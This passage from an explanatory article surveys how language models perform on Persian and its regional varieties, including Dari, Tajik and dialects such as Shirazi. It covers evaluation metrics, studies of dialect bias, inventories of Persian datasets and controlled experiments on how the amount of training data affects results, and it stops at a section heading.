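# Performance gaps and regional bias in language models for Persian and other under-resourced languages

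## Persian, its regional varieties and how models are tested on them

Language models learn from large amounts of text and then continue, translate, classify or answer other text. They usually do better in English than in languages with less text to learn from, and better in a language's official standard than in its regional forms. Both gaps affect Persian. About 91 million people speak it as a first language and some 35 million as a second. It has three national standards and is written in two scripts, but most of the Persian text used to train models comes from Iranian websites.

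The Iranian word for a university is *dāneshgāh*, but in Afghanistan it is *pohantoon*, a loan from Pashto, the country's other official language. *One Language, Three of Its Voices* (Arnob and Mahi, 2026) tested five small open models on translating sentences from each national standard into English. Bloomz, an older multilingual model, misread *pohantoon* as something unrelated. Results were far worse on Tajik, the Persian of Tajikistan. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 6.2 out of 100 on Iranian Persian, which is already poor, and 0.8 on Tajik. A 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, fine-tuned for Persian, read *pohantoon* correctly and scored 19.3 on Tajik, so small size alone does not explain the failure. All five models perform far below the strongest systems of late 2026.

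### Standards, regional Persian and neighbouring languages

A *variety* is any regional or national form of a language, whether people call it a dialect, an accent or a standard. Persian has three standard varieties. Iranian Persian has about 65 million native speakers. Dari, the standard in Afghanistan, has about 15 million native speakers, and slightly more people there speak it as a second language. Tajik has 10 to 11 million native speakers, mostly in Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

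Speakers of Iranian Persian, Dari and Tajik can largely understand one another in conversation, but they don't all use the same script. Iran and Afghanistan use the Perso-Arabic script, while Tajikistan has used Cyrillic since the Soviet period. Tajik spelling shows every vowel, as *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025) explains, while Perso-Arabic spelling omits most short vowels. Dari differs from Iranian Persian mainly in vocabulary. For example, a company is *kompani* in Kabul and *sherkat* in Tehran. Dari has no Wikipedia of its own, and Afghans mostly use the Iranian one.

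Besides its standard forms, Persian has many regional varieties, including those of Shiraz, Yazd, Isfahan and Khorasan in Iran, and those of Kabul and the Hazaras of the central highlands in Afghanistan. A research overview of the *Atlas of the Languages of Iran* puts the number of distinct Persian dialects in Iran at several hundred, and cites a survey of 72 dialects, mostly Persian, from Fars Province alone.

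Rasooli, Bakhtyari and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Standardization of Colloquial Persian*, describe Tehran's everyday speech as a form that most Iranians understand and use daily, whatever their region. "I say" is *miguyam* in formal writing and *migam* in speech, and Tehran itself becomes *Tehrun*. People type these forms online, while most Persian language software of the time assumed the formal ones. A model can therefore misread a Tehrani's text message because of its colloquial forms rather than any regional difference.

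Kurdish, Balochi, Gilaki, Mazandarani and Luri are separate languages from Persian, though all belong to the Iranic family, which extends well beyond Iran. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Dialectology* treats Khorasani, Dari and Tajik as varieties of one language and Kurdish as a more distant relative. Encyclopaedia Iranica places Kurdish and Balochi in the Northwestern branch of the family, along with Gilaki and Mazandarani from the Caspian coast. Persian and Luri are Southwestern, which makes Luri the closest of the five to Persian. Iranians commonly call Gilaki or Luri a *guyesh* ("dialect"), but that usage reflects prestige and official status more than grammar.

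*APARSIN* (Jafari, Azin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 14 Iranic varieties, with 100 sentences for each. It prints examples beside their Iranian Persian equivalents, which makes the differences easy to see.

| Variety | Where people speak it | Local form | Iranian Persian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirazi (Persian) | Fars, southern Iran | *kho pa chero namioy* | *ākhe pas cherā nemiāyi* | Then why don't you come? |
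| Hazaragi (Persian) | Central Afghanistan | *kalo jāleb khād bud* | *kheyli jāleb khāhad bud* | It would be very interesting. |
| Kalhori (Southern Kurdish) | Western Iran, Iraq | *ey gyān arrā shāragamān* | *ey jān barā-ye shahremān* | Oh, our dear city. |
| Semnani (separate Iranic language) | Semnan, north-central Iran | *khoshtona bakhow, martomona town ka* | *barā-ye khodet bokhor, barā-ye mardom bepush* | Eat for yourself, dress for others. |

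Someone from Tehran could probably guess the meaning of the Shirazi sentence, but most Tehranis would not understand the Semnani one. Studies often group such different varieties under one label. *Accent-Invariant Automatic Speech Recognition via Saliency-Driven Spectrogram Masking* (Sameti, Moridani and colleagues, 2025) lists ten "regional Persian accents", including Kurdish, Balochi and Luri, as well as Tajik. An average over that list combines errors caused by an Isfahani accent with errors caused by speaking another language, and the two need different remedies.

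### How a model learns and how testers score it

*Pretraining* comes first and uses a very large amount of raw text. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into short pieces (*tokens*), and the model adjusts its parameters to predict each next token. It learns little about a spelling or word that rarely occurs in that text. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Chatbots usually go through a further stage, *alignment*, which trains them towards the kind of answer people prefer.

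These stages affect regional language differently. *DiaLLM* (2026) took three open model families of 4 to 8 billion parameters, continued their pretraining on a collection covering 18 varieties of English, and compared what each later stage added. Scores on comprehension tests depended mostly on pretraining and fine-tuning. Alignment visibly changed how the models wrote, but this change did not show up in the scores. A model can thus understand a regional question and still answer in the standard variety, and a comprehension test will not detect this.

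Researchers test a model by giving it items it should not have seen in training and comparing its output with answers that people have prepared. Small choices in how the test is set up can affect the scores. Arnob and Mahi, for example, wrote their instructions in English, gave no worked examples, and marked an answer wrong unless it exactly matched a permitted label. Some low scores may therefore reflect a failure to follow instructions rather than a failure to understand Persian.

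Three scores recur in this field.

**Macro-F1** is for sorting tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that were right, and recall is the share of items deserving the label that the model found. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

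Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If a model labels 100 reviews positive when 90 are positive and 10 are negative, its accuracy is 90%, but its macro-F1 is 0.47, the average of 0.95 for the positive label and 0 for the negative. Something similar seems to have happened in the sentiment results of Jafari and colleagues, where four models, including GPT-4o, scored exactly 0.055 on Zoroastrian Dari, an endangered language of Yazd and Kerman that is distinct from the standard Dari of Afghanistan. With three labels, a model gets that score if it gives all 100 sentences the same label and only nine of them should have it.

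**BLEU** is for translation. It counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that a machine translation shares with a human one:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here each *p* is the share of the output's word sequences of that length that also occur in the human version, and *B* is a penalty for output that is too short. Suppose the human translation is "the weather suddenly became very cold" and the machine gives "the weather suddenly became cold". The shares are 5/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, the penalty is 0.82, and BLEU is about 58 out of 100. A reader would also accept "it turned freezing all at once", but it shares no word with the human version and scores 0. Text can also score well without any conversion. When Rasooli and colleagues compared unchanged colloquial Persian sentences with standard versions written by native speakers, the colloquial sentences scored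 46.4. Some papers report BLEU from 0 to 1, so GPT-4o's 0.208 on Shirazi in the tables of Jafari and colleagues is 20.8 on the 0-to-100 scale that Arnob and Mahi use.

**Word error rate** measures mistakes in speech transcripts. It is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If the speaker said "the weather suddenly became very cold" and the transcript reads "the weather certainly became cold", one of the six words is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 33%. Lower is better, and insertions can push the rate above 100%. Whisper medium, one size of OpenAI's open speech model, had a rate of 129.5% on the regional recordings of Sameti and colleagues before they fine-tuned it.

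Transcripts of speech are harder to score fairly when the variety has no fixed spelling, because a correct transcript can spell a word differently from the reference. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports error rates between 48.8% and 61.8% for eleven transcription systems on Emirati Arabic, and cautions that these spelling differences may account for part of the errors. Scoring regional Persian speech has the same problem.

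### Two senses of regional bias

"Regional bias" covers both *accuracy bias*, where a model is right less often for speakers from a particular region, and *prejudice*, where it produces hostile or stereotyped output about them.

English provides a clear example of accuracy bias. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) gave models including GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B the same multiple-choice questions in standard American English and in other English dialects, and accuracy was lower on average in the other dialects. On questions that a model had answered correctly in the standard wording, accuracy in Singaporean and African American English fell by 5 to 16 points for a set of yes/no questions and by 7 to 20 for a broad set of exam questions. These ranges overstate the loss in everyday use because they exclude questions the model first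 got wrong, so chance changes in its answers could only lower its accuracy.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) had models associate the writers of standard and dialect texts with personal traits, and the models judged the dialect writers less favourably. To check whether the models were simply mistaking dialect for bad spelling, the researchers altered each word of the standard text with a probability of 50%. The models still showed a pronounced bias against dialect that deviation from the standard alone could not explain.

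Accuracy bias and prejudice against a variety's speakers can occur separately. For example, a model might classify 80 of 100 Shirazi reviews correctly, and 80 of the same reviews in standard Persian, but guess that the Shirazi writers have menial jobs when a user asks about their occupations. Conversely, Qwen2.5's sharp drop in accuracy on Tajik is a large accuracy bias, but the score is not evidence of hostility towards Tajiks.

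Replies in the wrong variety can be a problem of accuracy or of bias. When Fleisig, Smith and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in ten varieties of English for *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, the models defaulted to standard English, and native speakers also found stereotyping in the replies to non-standard varieties. In Persian, Arnob and Mahi found an accuracy error, with some models rewriting Dari into the Tehran standard. One user reported the reverse on OpenAI's forum, in *Voice Output Defaults to Afghan Dari Instead of Standard Iranian Persian*, complaining that ChatGPT and the video generator Sora responded in Dari to requests for "Persian" speech. A single complaint cannot show how often this happens.

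### Measuring a gap

A *performance gap* is the difference between a model's scores on comparable tests in two languages or varieties. The main difficulty in measuring one is making sure the tests are comparable.

A *parallel test* presents the same content in each variety, so that only the form differs. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) built one for Vietnamese, covering four tasks and pairing standard items with versions that keep the meaning but use dialects from six regional groups. If the model answers the standard item correctly and the regional one wrongly, the wording is the likely cause. Separate collections of standard and regional text don't support that conclusion, because the regional items may just be harder.

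The Persian speech results are hard to interpret without parallel material. After Sameti and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper medium on Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, its word error rate was 30.7% on standard Persian and 70.4% on regional speech. But the standard test recordings came from Common Voice too, while the regional ones came from television, radio and video sites and had different sentences, speakers and microphones, so we can't tell how much of the 40-point gap is due to accent. Before fine-tuning, the smaller Whisper base did worse on the standard recordings (186.4%) than on the regional ones (128.6%).

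Even tests with parallel content have limits. Tajik differs from Iranian Persian in both script and vocabulary, and Arnob and Mahi acknowledge that their test cannot separate the effects of the two. Jafari and colleagues translated a shared set of sentences into their varieties, which is a good design for comparing regions, but their translation and sentiment tables have no row for standard Persian. Readers therefore cannot use those tables to calculate the gap between standard Persian and the regional varieties, the comparison most of them will want.

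Then there is chance. A test is a sample, and another 100 sentences would have given a somewhat different score. For accuracy, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* the number of test items. A model that gets 70% on 100 sentences has a margin of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.09, so the plausible range runs from about 61% to 79%. On 1,000 sentences the margin shrinks to just under 3 points. Ten times the work buys roughly a threefold gain in precision.

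When two scores come from different sentences, the gap between them is less certain than either score. If a model gets 70% on 100 standard sentences and 60% on 100 different regional ones, the margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 13 points, so the true gap could be zero. A parallel test uses the same 100 sentences in both forms. If the model got 12 of them right only in the standard form and 2 right only in the regional form, the gap would still be 10 points, but the margin would fall to about 7 because sentences it got right or wrong in both forms no longer add noise. Parallel tests are therefore more precise as well as fairer.

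The formula works only for plain accuracy. For macro-F1, BLEU or word error rate, researchers can use the *bootstrap*. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recompute the score. They do this a thousand times or more and keep the middle 95% of the results. Arnob and Mahi did not use the bootstrap, and they list this among their limitations. Their 1,000 translation items also covered all three national standards, so the Tajik score is based on fewer than 1,000.

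*PerHalluEval* (2025), which tests whether models invent facts in Persian, compared questions about specifically Persian matters with general ones. It found that the 95% confidence intervals overlapped and concluded that the differences were not statistically significant. But two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, which depends on the interval around the difference itself. For example, with 1,000 questions in each group, scores of 70% and 65% have overlapping intervals (67 to 73 and 62 to 68), but the 5-point difference has a margin of error of 4.1 points, so its interval excludes zero.

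## Surveys of the data that exist for Persian

Researchers often attribute the weakness of language models in Persian to a shortage of data. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Persian* (2025), for example, cites the relative scarcity of Persian resources before reporting any test results. But researchers call a very wide range of languages "low-resource". Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of some 80,000 papers in the main archive of research on language technology. They found that term or a similar one applied to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. Researchers also mean different things by it. According to *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), some mean a lack of data and tools, while others mean a lack of money or trained people, or that speakers have no say in what gets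 built for them.

### Ranking whole languages

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) gives a widely used ranking of about 2,500 languages in six classes, numbered 0 to 5. It measures the raw text in each language by the number of Wikipedia pages. It measures labelled data by the number of datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, which both distribute such data to researchers. Class 0, the "Left-Behinds", has 2,191 languages with about a billion speakers in total, while Class 5, the "Winners", has seven languages with 2.5 billion speakers.

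*Aya Dataset* (2024), which presents a multilingual collection of instructions for training chatbots, puts Persian among the high-resource languages, those in classes 4 and 5. Persian must be in class 4, because class 5 contains only English, Spanish, French, German, Japanese, Arabic and Mandarin. Joshi and colleagues described class 4 languages as having about as much raw text as those in class 5, which they called the Winners, but less labelled data. Tajik is in one of classes 0 to 2.

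The ranking is crude because Joshi and colleagues counted datasets, not the examples inside them. They did so because tasks differ in how much data they need and in the unit (hours of speech, pairs of sentences). A set of 989 forum questions would therefore count for as much as a million translated sentence pairs, and Persian has one of each. The ranking also depends on which catalogues are used. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, redid the classification after adding the datasets on Hugging Face, a free public site for sharing data and models. Eighty-seven languages changed class, 84 of them upwards, and Azerbaijani jumped from class 1 to class 4.

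Naming can also lead surveys to misjudge how much data a language has. Ranathunga and de Silva noticed that "Sinhala" was in class 0 and "Sinhalese", another name for the same language, was in class 1. Massoud and Ahmadi give Malay only 24 out of 100 on their index because researchers file most data from the Malay-Indonesian continuum under the code for Indonesian. Dari is vulnerable to the same problem because it has no Wikipedia of its own, so it scores zero in a count of Wikipedia pages.

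Ranking whole languages also does not show how resources differ between tasks. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues that a language can be short of data for one task and well supplied for another. A Persian spelling checker and a program that reads Persian medical notes, for example, need quite different data, and having plenty for one does not help with the other.

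### Raw text

*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) is the most detailed survey of Persian data. It reviews 34 text resources available by July 2026, of which nine are collections of raw or paired text and 25 are labeled or serve as tests. It covers standard Iranian Persian and excludes Dari and Tajik, because counting their speakers while reviewing mostly Iranian data would overstate the coverage.

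Raw Persian text is plentiful. The largest collection in the review, Matina, holds 72.9 billion tokens after deduplication, and hmBlogs has more than 6.8 billion tokens from nearly 20 million blog posts. Translation data include a million sentence pairs from literary works and 554,621 lines of film subtitles.

Mortazavi and colleagues also looked at Persian's share of the web, using two measurements from July 2026. One is by the survey firm W3Techs, which counts websites, and the other is by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which model developers draw much of their text. A third estimate, from April 2026, is *WWW State of Multilingualism* by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet. It gives separate figures for the whole web and for the million most visited sites.

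| Language | Websites (W3Techs) | Pages (Common Crawl) | Pages, whole web (OBDILCI) | Pages, most visited sites (OBDILCI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.6% | 40.58% | 20.08% | 21.77% |
| Turkish | 1.6% | 1.35% | 1.14% | 1.76% |
| Persian | 0.9% | 0.70% | 0.86% | 0.28% |
| Arabic | 0.6% | 0.65% | 3.65% | 1.60% |

The sources' estimates of web share differ by a factor of two for English and more than fivefold for Arabic. They are closer for Persian, except on the most visited sites, where OBDILCI warns that the selection favours European languages. About 1.1% of the world's people speak Persian as a first language, so its share of the web is somewhat low for its number of speakers, but not tiny.

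The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses worldwide, and that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. Persian is also underrepresented, but only mildly.

Model developers already have more Persian text than they use. *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, draws on FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text in languages other than English. FineWeb2 contains 51 million Persian documents, 1.12% of the total. The developers listed Persian among 20 high-resource languages and kept only the best 10% or 33% of the documents in each. Definitions of "high-resource" vary, however. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which compares several such collections, counts only 10 high-resource languages in FineWeb2. Exactly ten languages there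 have more than 100 million documents, so Persian presumably counts as medium-resource.

None of these totals shows which varieties of Persian the text is in. A collection of 72.9 billion tokens could contain a great deal of Shirazi or almost none.

### Labelled data, task by task

Labelled data takes human work, and here the supply is uneven. The table gives a selection from the inventory of Mortazavi and colleagues.

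| Task | Persian dataset | Size | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking parts of speech | Peykare | about 10 million words | Broad written Persian |
| Parsing (working out sentence structure) | PerDT and Seraji | 645,790 tokens | Several genres |
| Entity recognition (marking names of people, places and so on) | NSURL-2019 | 1,029,822 tokens | News |
| Sentiment | MirasOpinion | 93,868 documents | Online shopping |
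| Summarisation | pn-summary | 93,207 articles | Six news agencies |
| Knowledge and reasoning | PersianMMLU | 20,192 questions | Persian exams |
| Inference (does one sentence follow from another?) | FarsTail | 10,367 examples | Multiple-choice questions |
| Irony | Persian irony corpus | 4,339 posts | Twitter |

The three news collections in this inventory are well suited to finding politicians' names in Persian newspapers, but the inventory has no medical collection for finding drug names in clinic notes. Legal text is about as poorly covered. The FarsEval-PKBETS benchmark includes medical and legal questions, but it has 4,000 questions across all its subjects and is meant for testing models, not training them.

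Regional Persian is the worst covered, and none of the 34 resources is a collection of regional speech or writing. The closest is HarfoSokhan, whose six million pairs of colloquial and formal sentences cover the difference between spoken and written Persian, not between the Persian of Shiraz and Tehran. The inventory omits the test by Jafari and colleagues, which covers regional varieties, but its 100 sentences per variety would add little. Speech data is similar, with hundreds of hours of recordings but few dialect labels. Natural conversation is also scarce.

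Even where the totals look large, the datasets are often incompatible. The three named-entity datasets use different label sets, with six types of name in ARMAN and seven in PEYMA and NSURL-2019. The two parsing datasets split words differently, so a model trained on both would learn inconsistent word segmentation. The 10,367 inference examples come from only 3,539 exam questions, about three per question, so they are less varied than 10,367 independent examples would be. Some of the largest datasets are large because they were built automatically. PersianPunc, for example, has 17 million punctuation-restoration samples constructed automatically from existing text.

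Mortazavi and colleagues conclude that Persian is "annotation-scarce", meaning that raw text is abundant but many tasks, domains and varieties lack usable labels. They also list missing licences, dead links and obsolete software as obstacles. Their evidence for these obstacles is weaker than the inventory itself, because they judged quality from published descriptions and did not check every download. Ranathunga and de Silva offer some outside support. Of the 56 papers they examined that introduced new datasets at a 2022 conference on language resources, only five had put the data in a public repository. That sample covered many languages, however, and access may be no worse for Persian than for Turkish or Polish. The review has no comparison that would settle this.

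### Labels measured against the web

The review does compare Persian with English on four tasks. English has far more of everything, so Mortazavi and colleagues ask whether Persian has as many labels as its share of the web would lead one to expect. They call the measure *web-normalised annotation density*:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{Persian labels} \,/\, \text{English labels}}{\text{Persian web share} \,/\, \text{English web share}}$$

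The web ratio from the Common Crawl figures is 0.7039 / 40.5782 = 0.01735, or about one Persian page for every 58 English pages. A density of 1 means that Persian labels are in proportion to Persian pages.

For natural language inference, the Persian dataset has 10,367 examples, and the two English datasets chosen for comparison, SNLI and MultiNLI, have about 1.003 million combined. The ratio of Persian to English examples is 0.0103, and dividing it by 0.01735 gives a density of about 0.6. Persian would need about 17,400 examples to reach a density of 1.

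| Task | Persian labels | English labels | Persian / English | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 10,367 examples | about 1.003 million | 0.0103 | 0.6 |
| Summarisation | 93,207 articles | 312,084 | 0.299 | 17.2 |
| Parsing | 645,790 tokens | 1,102,940 | 0.586 | 33.8 |
| News entity recognition | 1,029,822 tokens | 301,418 | 3.42 | 197 |

The Persian density of 197 depends heavily on which datasets are compared. The English figure counts only CoNLL-2003, a small dataset that became the standard test for named entity recognition, though English has many other entity collections. If a fuller count came to ten times as much English data, the Persian density would fall to about 20. Keeping the original English figure but replacing NSURL-2019 with PEYMA, which has 302,530 tokens, lowers the density to 58.

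The comparison for inference errs in the opposite direction because it sets one Persian dataset against two of the largest English ones. Against SNLI alone, which has about 570,000 examples, the Persian density would be 1.05. Inference, the only task below the baseline, would then slightly exceed it.

Mortazavi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the English comparator, so they give no average across tasks. But they treat the wide spread, from 0.6 to 197, as their main finding, and some of that spread comes from measuring inference against a high English total and entity recognition against a low one.

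The results also depend on the web baseline. Using OBDILCI's whole-web shares raises the ratio from 0.017 to 0.043 and reduces every density by the same factor, to 0.24 for inference and 80 for entity recognition. The order of the four tasks stays the same because their densities share a divisor.

A more basic problem is that a density of 1 would give Persian only one labelled example for every 58 in English. Having fewer Persian websites does not reduce the number of examples a model needs to learn to parse Persian. Persian would need a density of 58 to have as much labelled data as English, and it reaches that only in entity recognition. It has 59% as many tokens as English for parsing and 30% as many articles for summarisation, which are respectable totals, but only 1% as much data for inference. These percentages are easier to interpret than the densities, and they support the same conclusion,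 that Persian is well supplied for some tasks and poorly for others.

### Dari, Tajik and the smaller Iranic languages

Tajik has much less data than Iranian Persian. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports 688,384 Tajik documents with about 396 million words, or one document for every 74 in Persian in the same collection. Iranian Persian and Dari together have seven or eight times as many native speakers as Tajik, so the gap per speaker is still roughly tenfold. *Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists a separate Tajik web corpus with 319,298 documents and 168.5 million words.

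Part of the reason may be that Tajiks often publish in Russian. According to W3Techs' *Distribution of content languages among websites that use Tajikistan as server location* (2026), 43.3% of sites hosted in the country use Russian and 34.7% use Tajik. The sample is probably a few hundred sites, since Tamil and Romanian each have a 0.3% share, which could be a single site. It also excludes Tajik sites hosted abroad.

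The labelled data for Tajik consists largely of word lists. *TajikNLP* (2026) describes a part-of-speech set of 52,508 entries, drawn mainly from dictionaries and a textbook and labelled by hand. Peykare, the Iranian equivalent, has about ten million words. For sentiment, *TajikNLP* offers a list of about 3,500 words, while Iranian Persian has 93,868 labelled documents. *TajPersLexon* (2026) pairs about 40,000 Tajik words with their Persian equivalents.

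Converting text between Cyrillic and Perso-Arabic script would make Iranian data usable for Tajik, but building a converter also requires paired examples. *ParsTranslit* (2025) gathers the paired datasets available in September 2025. They include about 264,000 pairs of lines of poetry, many of them from medieval epics such as the *Shahnameh*, and about 26,000 pairs of prose. A converter trained mostly on medieval poetry may work poorly on modern Tajik news.

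Dari is harder to count because web collections tend to classify it as Persian. Common Crawl's language detector has a single category for Persian in Perso-Arabic script, so the 0.70% it classifies as Persian includes an unknown amount of Afghan text. Labelled Dari data is rare. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) presents a collection of Afghans' own accounts of stress in their lives, and describes earlier Dari collections as news text or reactions to events. *Bhaasha, Bhasa, Zaban* (2025), a survey of South Asian languages, counts 84 Iranic languages in the region and finds only a few resources for them.

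The smaller Iranic languages of Iran have even less data. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) reports that of more than 100 papers on processing Kurdish, only a handful cover varieties other than Central and Northern Kurdish. It describes Southern Kurdish, Laki, Zazaki and Hawrami as almost absent from language technology. Universal Dependencies, the international project that hosts both Persian parsing collections, lists Gilaki in its index but has no data for it.

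Machine labelling can quickly even out the amount of labelled data across languages. *FiNERweb* (2025), an entity recognition dataset labelled by language models, has 2,498 documents in Persian and 2,493 in Central Kurdish. But the quality of the labels depends on how well the models understand each language, and they probably understand Kurdish less well.

### Whether scarcity explains the errors

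Massoud and Ahmadi tested how well counts of data predict performance. Their index scores 8,168 languages on six kinds of resource, including text collections, benchmarks, grammars and dictionaries. They had three open systems translate Bible verses into and out of English for 807 of those languages. The number of text collections that include a language had a rank correlation of 0.49 with translation quality, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Some of that correlation was circular, because one of the collections, MADLAD-400, was also the training data for one of the systems. Without that collection, the correlation fell to 0.33. For reading comprehension, the best predictor was the amount of parallel text, at 0.69, but that test covered only 112 languages, most of them relatively well supplied. The index records whether a language is present in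 a collection, not how much usable text it has there.

A correlation between the volume of text in a language and models' scores in it could have other causes. Ranathunga and de Silva found that the number of Wikipedia articles in a language rises with the economic output of its speakers (correlation 0.56). Wealth probably also brings more researchers and better-made tests, which, like the volume of text, could raise a language's scores.

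Mortazavi and colleagues note that a model can fail in Persian because of its size, its tokenizer, the language of the instructions, a badly built test or missing labels, and that their inventory cannot separate these causes. They do not claim to know why the gaps in the data arose, but mention funding and geopolitical restrictions as possible reasons.

Scarcity of text could plausibly explain the low Tajik scores that Arnob and Mahi recorded, but so could the script and the vocabulary. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary the amount of training data and keep everything else the same, since counting the available text is not enough.

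## Controlled experiments on the amount of training data

Since 2023, researchers have trained thousands of models on different amounts of text to measure the effects of data scarcity. Nearly all of these experiments compare whole languages, so applying their results to varieties of Persian such as Dari or Shirazi requires extrapolation.

### Why a small share hurts

During pretraining, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Its *loss* on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A confident right guess therefore costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all the text. Grouping the tokens by variety splits that average into parts:

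$$L = \sum_v s_v L_v$$

Here *s* is a variety's share of the tokens and *L* with the subscript *v* is the average loss on them. A rare variety has little weight in this sum. If a model trained on Tajik and Persian documents of equal length in FineWeb2's ratio of 1 to 74, lowering its Tajik loss by 0.74 would reduce the total only as much as lowering its Persian loss by 0.01.

Where two varieties of a language differ, a model favors the more common form. Suppose that 99 of every 100 Persian sentences about working for a company use the Iranian *sherkat* and one uses the Afghan *kompani*. If nothing earlier in the sentence shows where the writer is from, the model gets its lowest average loss by giving *sherkat* a probability of 0.99 and *kompani* 0.01. Its loss is then 0.01 on each Iranian sentence and 4.6 on each Afghan one, but the average is only 0.06. A chatbot that always picks the most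 likely word would write *sherkat* every time, even though 1% of the training sentences use *kompani*. An earlier mention of Kabul could make the model favor *kompani*, but only if it was trained on enough Afghan text to learn the connection.

Developers can choose how much weight to give a language regardless of how much text it has. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate numbers for each language's share of the training text and for how much its errors should matter. A developer who wanted Tajik errors to matter more could train the model on the same Tajik text several times, although repetition adds no new words or facts.

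Having fewer examples also gives a model less to generalise from. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a program that sorts Persian reviews into positive and negative has an error rate of

$$\text{error} = 0.10 + \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of labelled examples in the variety concerned. The 0.10 is the error that would remain with unlimited data, perhaps because some reviews are ambiguous. With 10,000 examples of standard Persian the error is 12%, and with 100 examples of a regional variety it is 30%. If the regional variety makes up 1% of the test, the overall error is 0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × 30 = 12.2%. Overall accuracy is then 87.8%, almost the same as the 88% on standard Persian, and the average hides an error rate two and a half times as high.

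Suppose the developers can pay for 300 more labelled examples. Spending the money on the regional variety would cut its error from 30% to 20% and raise overall accuracy by 0.1 points, while spending it on standard Persian would raise overall accuracy by 0.03 points. A test of 1,000 reviews would show neither change, because its margin of error is about 2 points and only ten of its reviews are regional. Developers who look only at the overall score cannot tell which choice was better.

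### Varying the amount of text

Real models follow curves of roughly this shape, steep at first and then flatter. For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained 1,989 small models, each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or a billion tokens of a single language. They covered 252 languages, only 28 of which had a billion tokens available. With 1 million tokens, models of 5 million and 30 million parameters performed about equally well, so a larger model did not make up for a severe shortage of data.

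Iranian Persian is above the top of that scale. MirasText alone, an older web collection in the inventory of Mortazavi and colleagues, has 1.43 billion tokens. Tajik, with about 396 million words in FineWeb2, is somewhere near the top. Regional varieties such as Shirazi may well fall below the bottom, though nobody has counted their text.

Experiments since 2023 have tested data shortages in larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) simulated a shortage by capping German at 50 million, 100 million, 500 million or a billion tokens and mixing it with unlimited English. They repeated this with French and Swahili and trained more than 2,000 models in all, with 101 to 805 million parameters each. The lowest loss on unseen German text fell steadily as the cap rose, and larger models did better at each cap.

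A capped language soon runs out of fresh text. The number of times the model reads the same text is

$$r = \frac{h \times D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

where *h* is the scarce language's share of the training mix, the numerator's *D* is the total number of training tokens, and the denominator's *D* is the amount of different text available in that language. Sedova's team trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter, so a 143-million-parameter model read some 14 billion tokens. If 5% of those were German, that is about 715 million tokens. Under the billion-token cap the model would never read the same text twice, but under the 50-million cap it would read everything 14 times. After too many readings a model starts to memorise, and its loss on new German text rises.

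Earlier work, which trained on a single source, found that about four readings were nearly as good as fresh text. With English in the mix, the best number rose to 15 or 20. Sedova and colleagues estimate what the repeated text is worth with this formula:

$$D_{\text{worth}} = D_{\text{target}}\left(1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right)$$

The constant *r₁* comes from fitting the curve to the experiments. As *r* grows, the exponential term approaches zero and the value levels off at (1 + *r₁*) times that of the original text, so repeating a small collection helps only up to that limit.

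The same team also varied how strictly they filtered English web text for quality. Late in training, a model trained repeatedly on the top 1% of documents had a loss of 2.80, while one trained on the broader band from the 90th to the 99th percentile reached 2.33. Discarding most documents may be harmless for a language with plenty of text, such as Iranian Persian, but for Tajik, which has less text, a strict filter could hurt the model more than it helps.

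German with capped training data is still an easier case than a scarce language. The capped text is sampled from a large and varied web, so even 50 million tokens will cover many subjects. Scarce languages often have a narrow range of sources as well. Most of the paired Tajik–Persian data, for example, is medieval verse. The German curves probably understate the damage in such cases.

### Help from other languages

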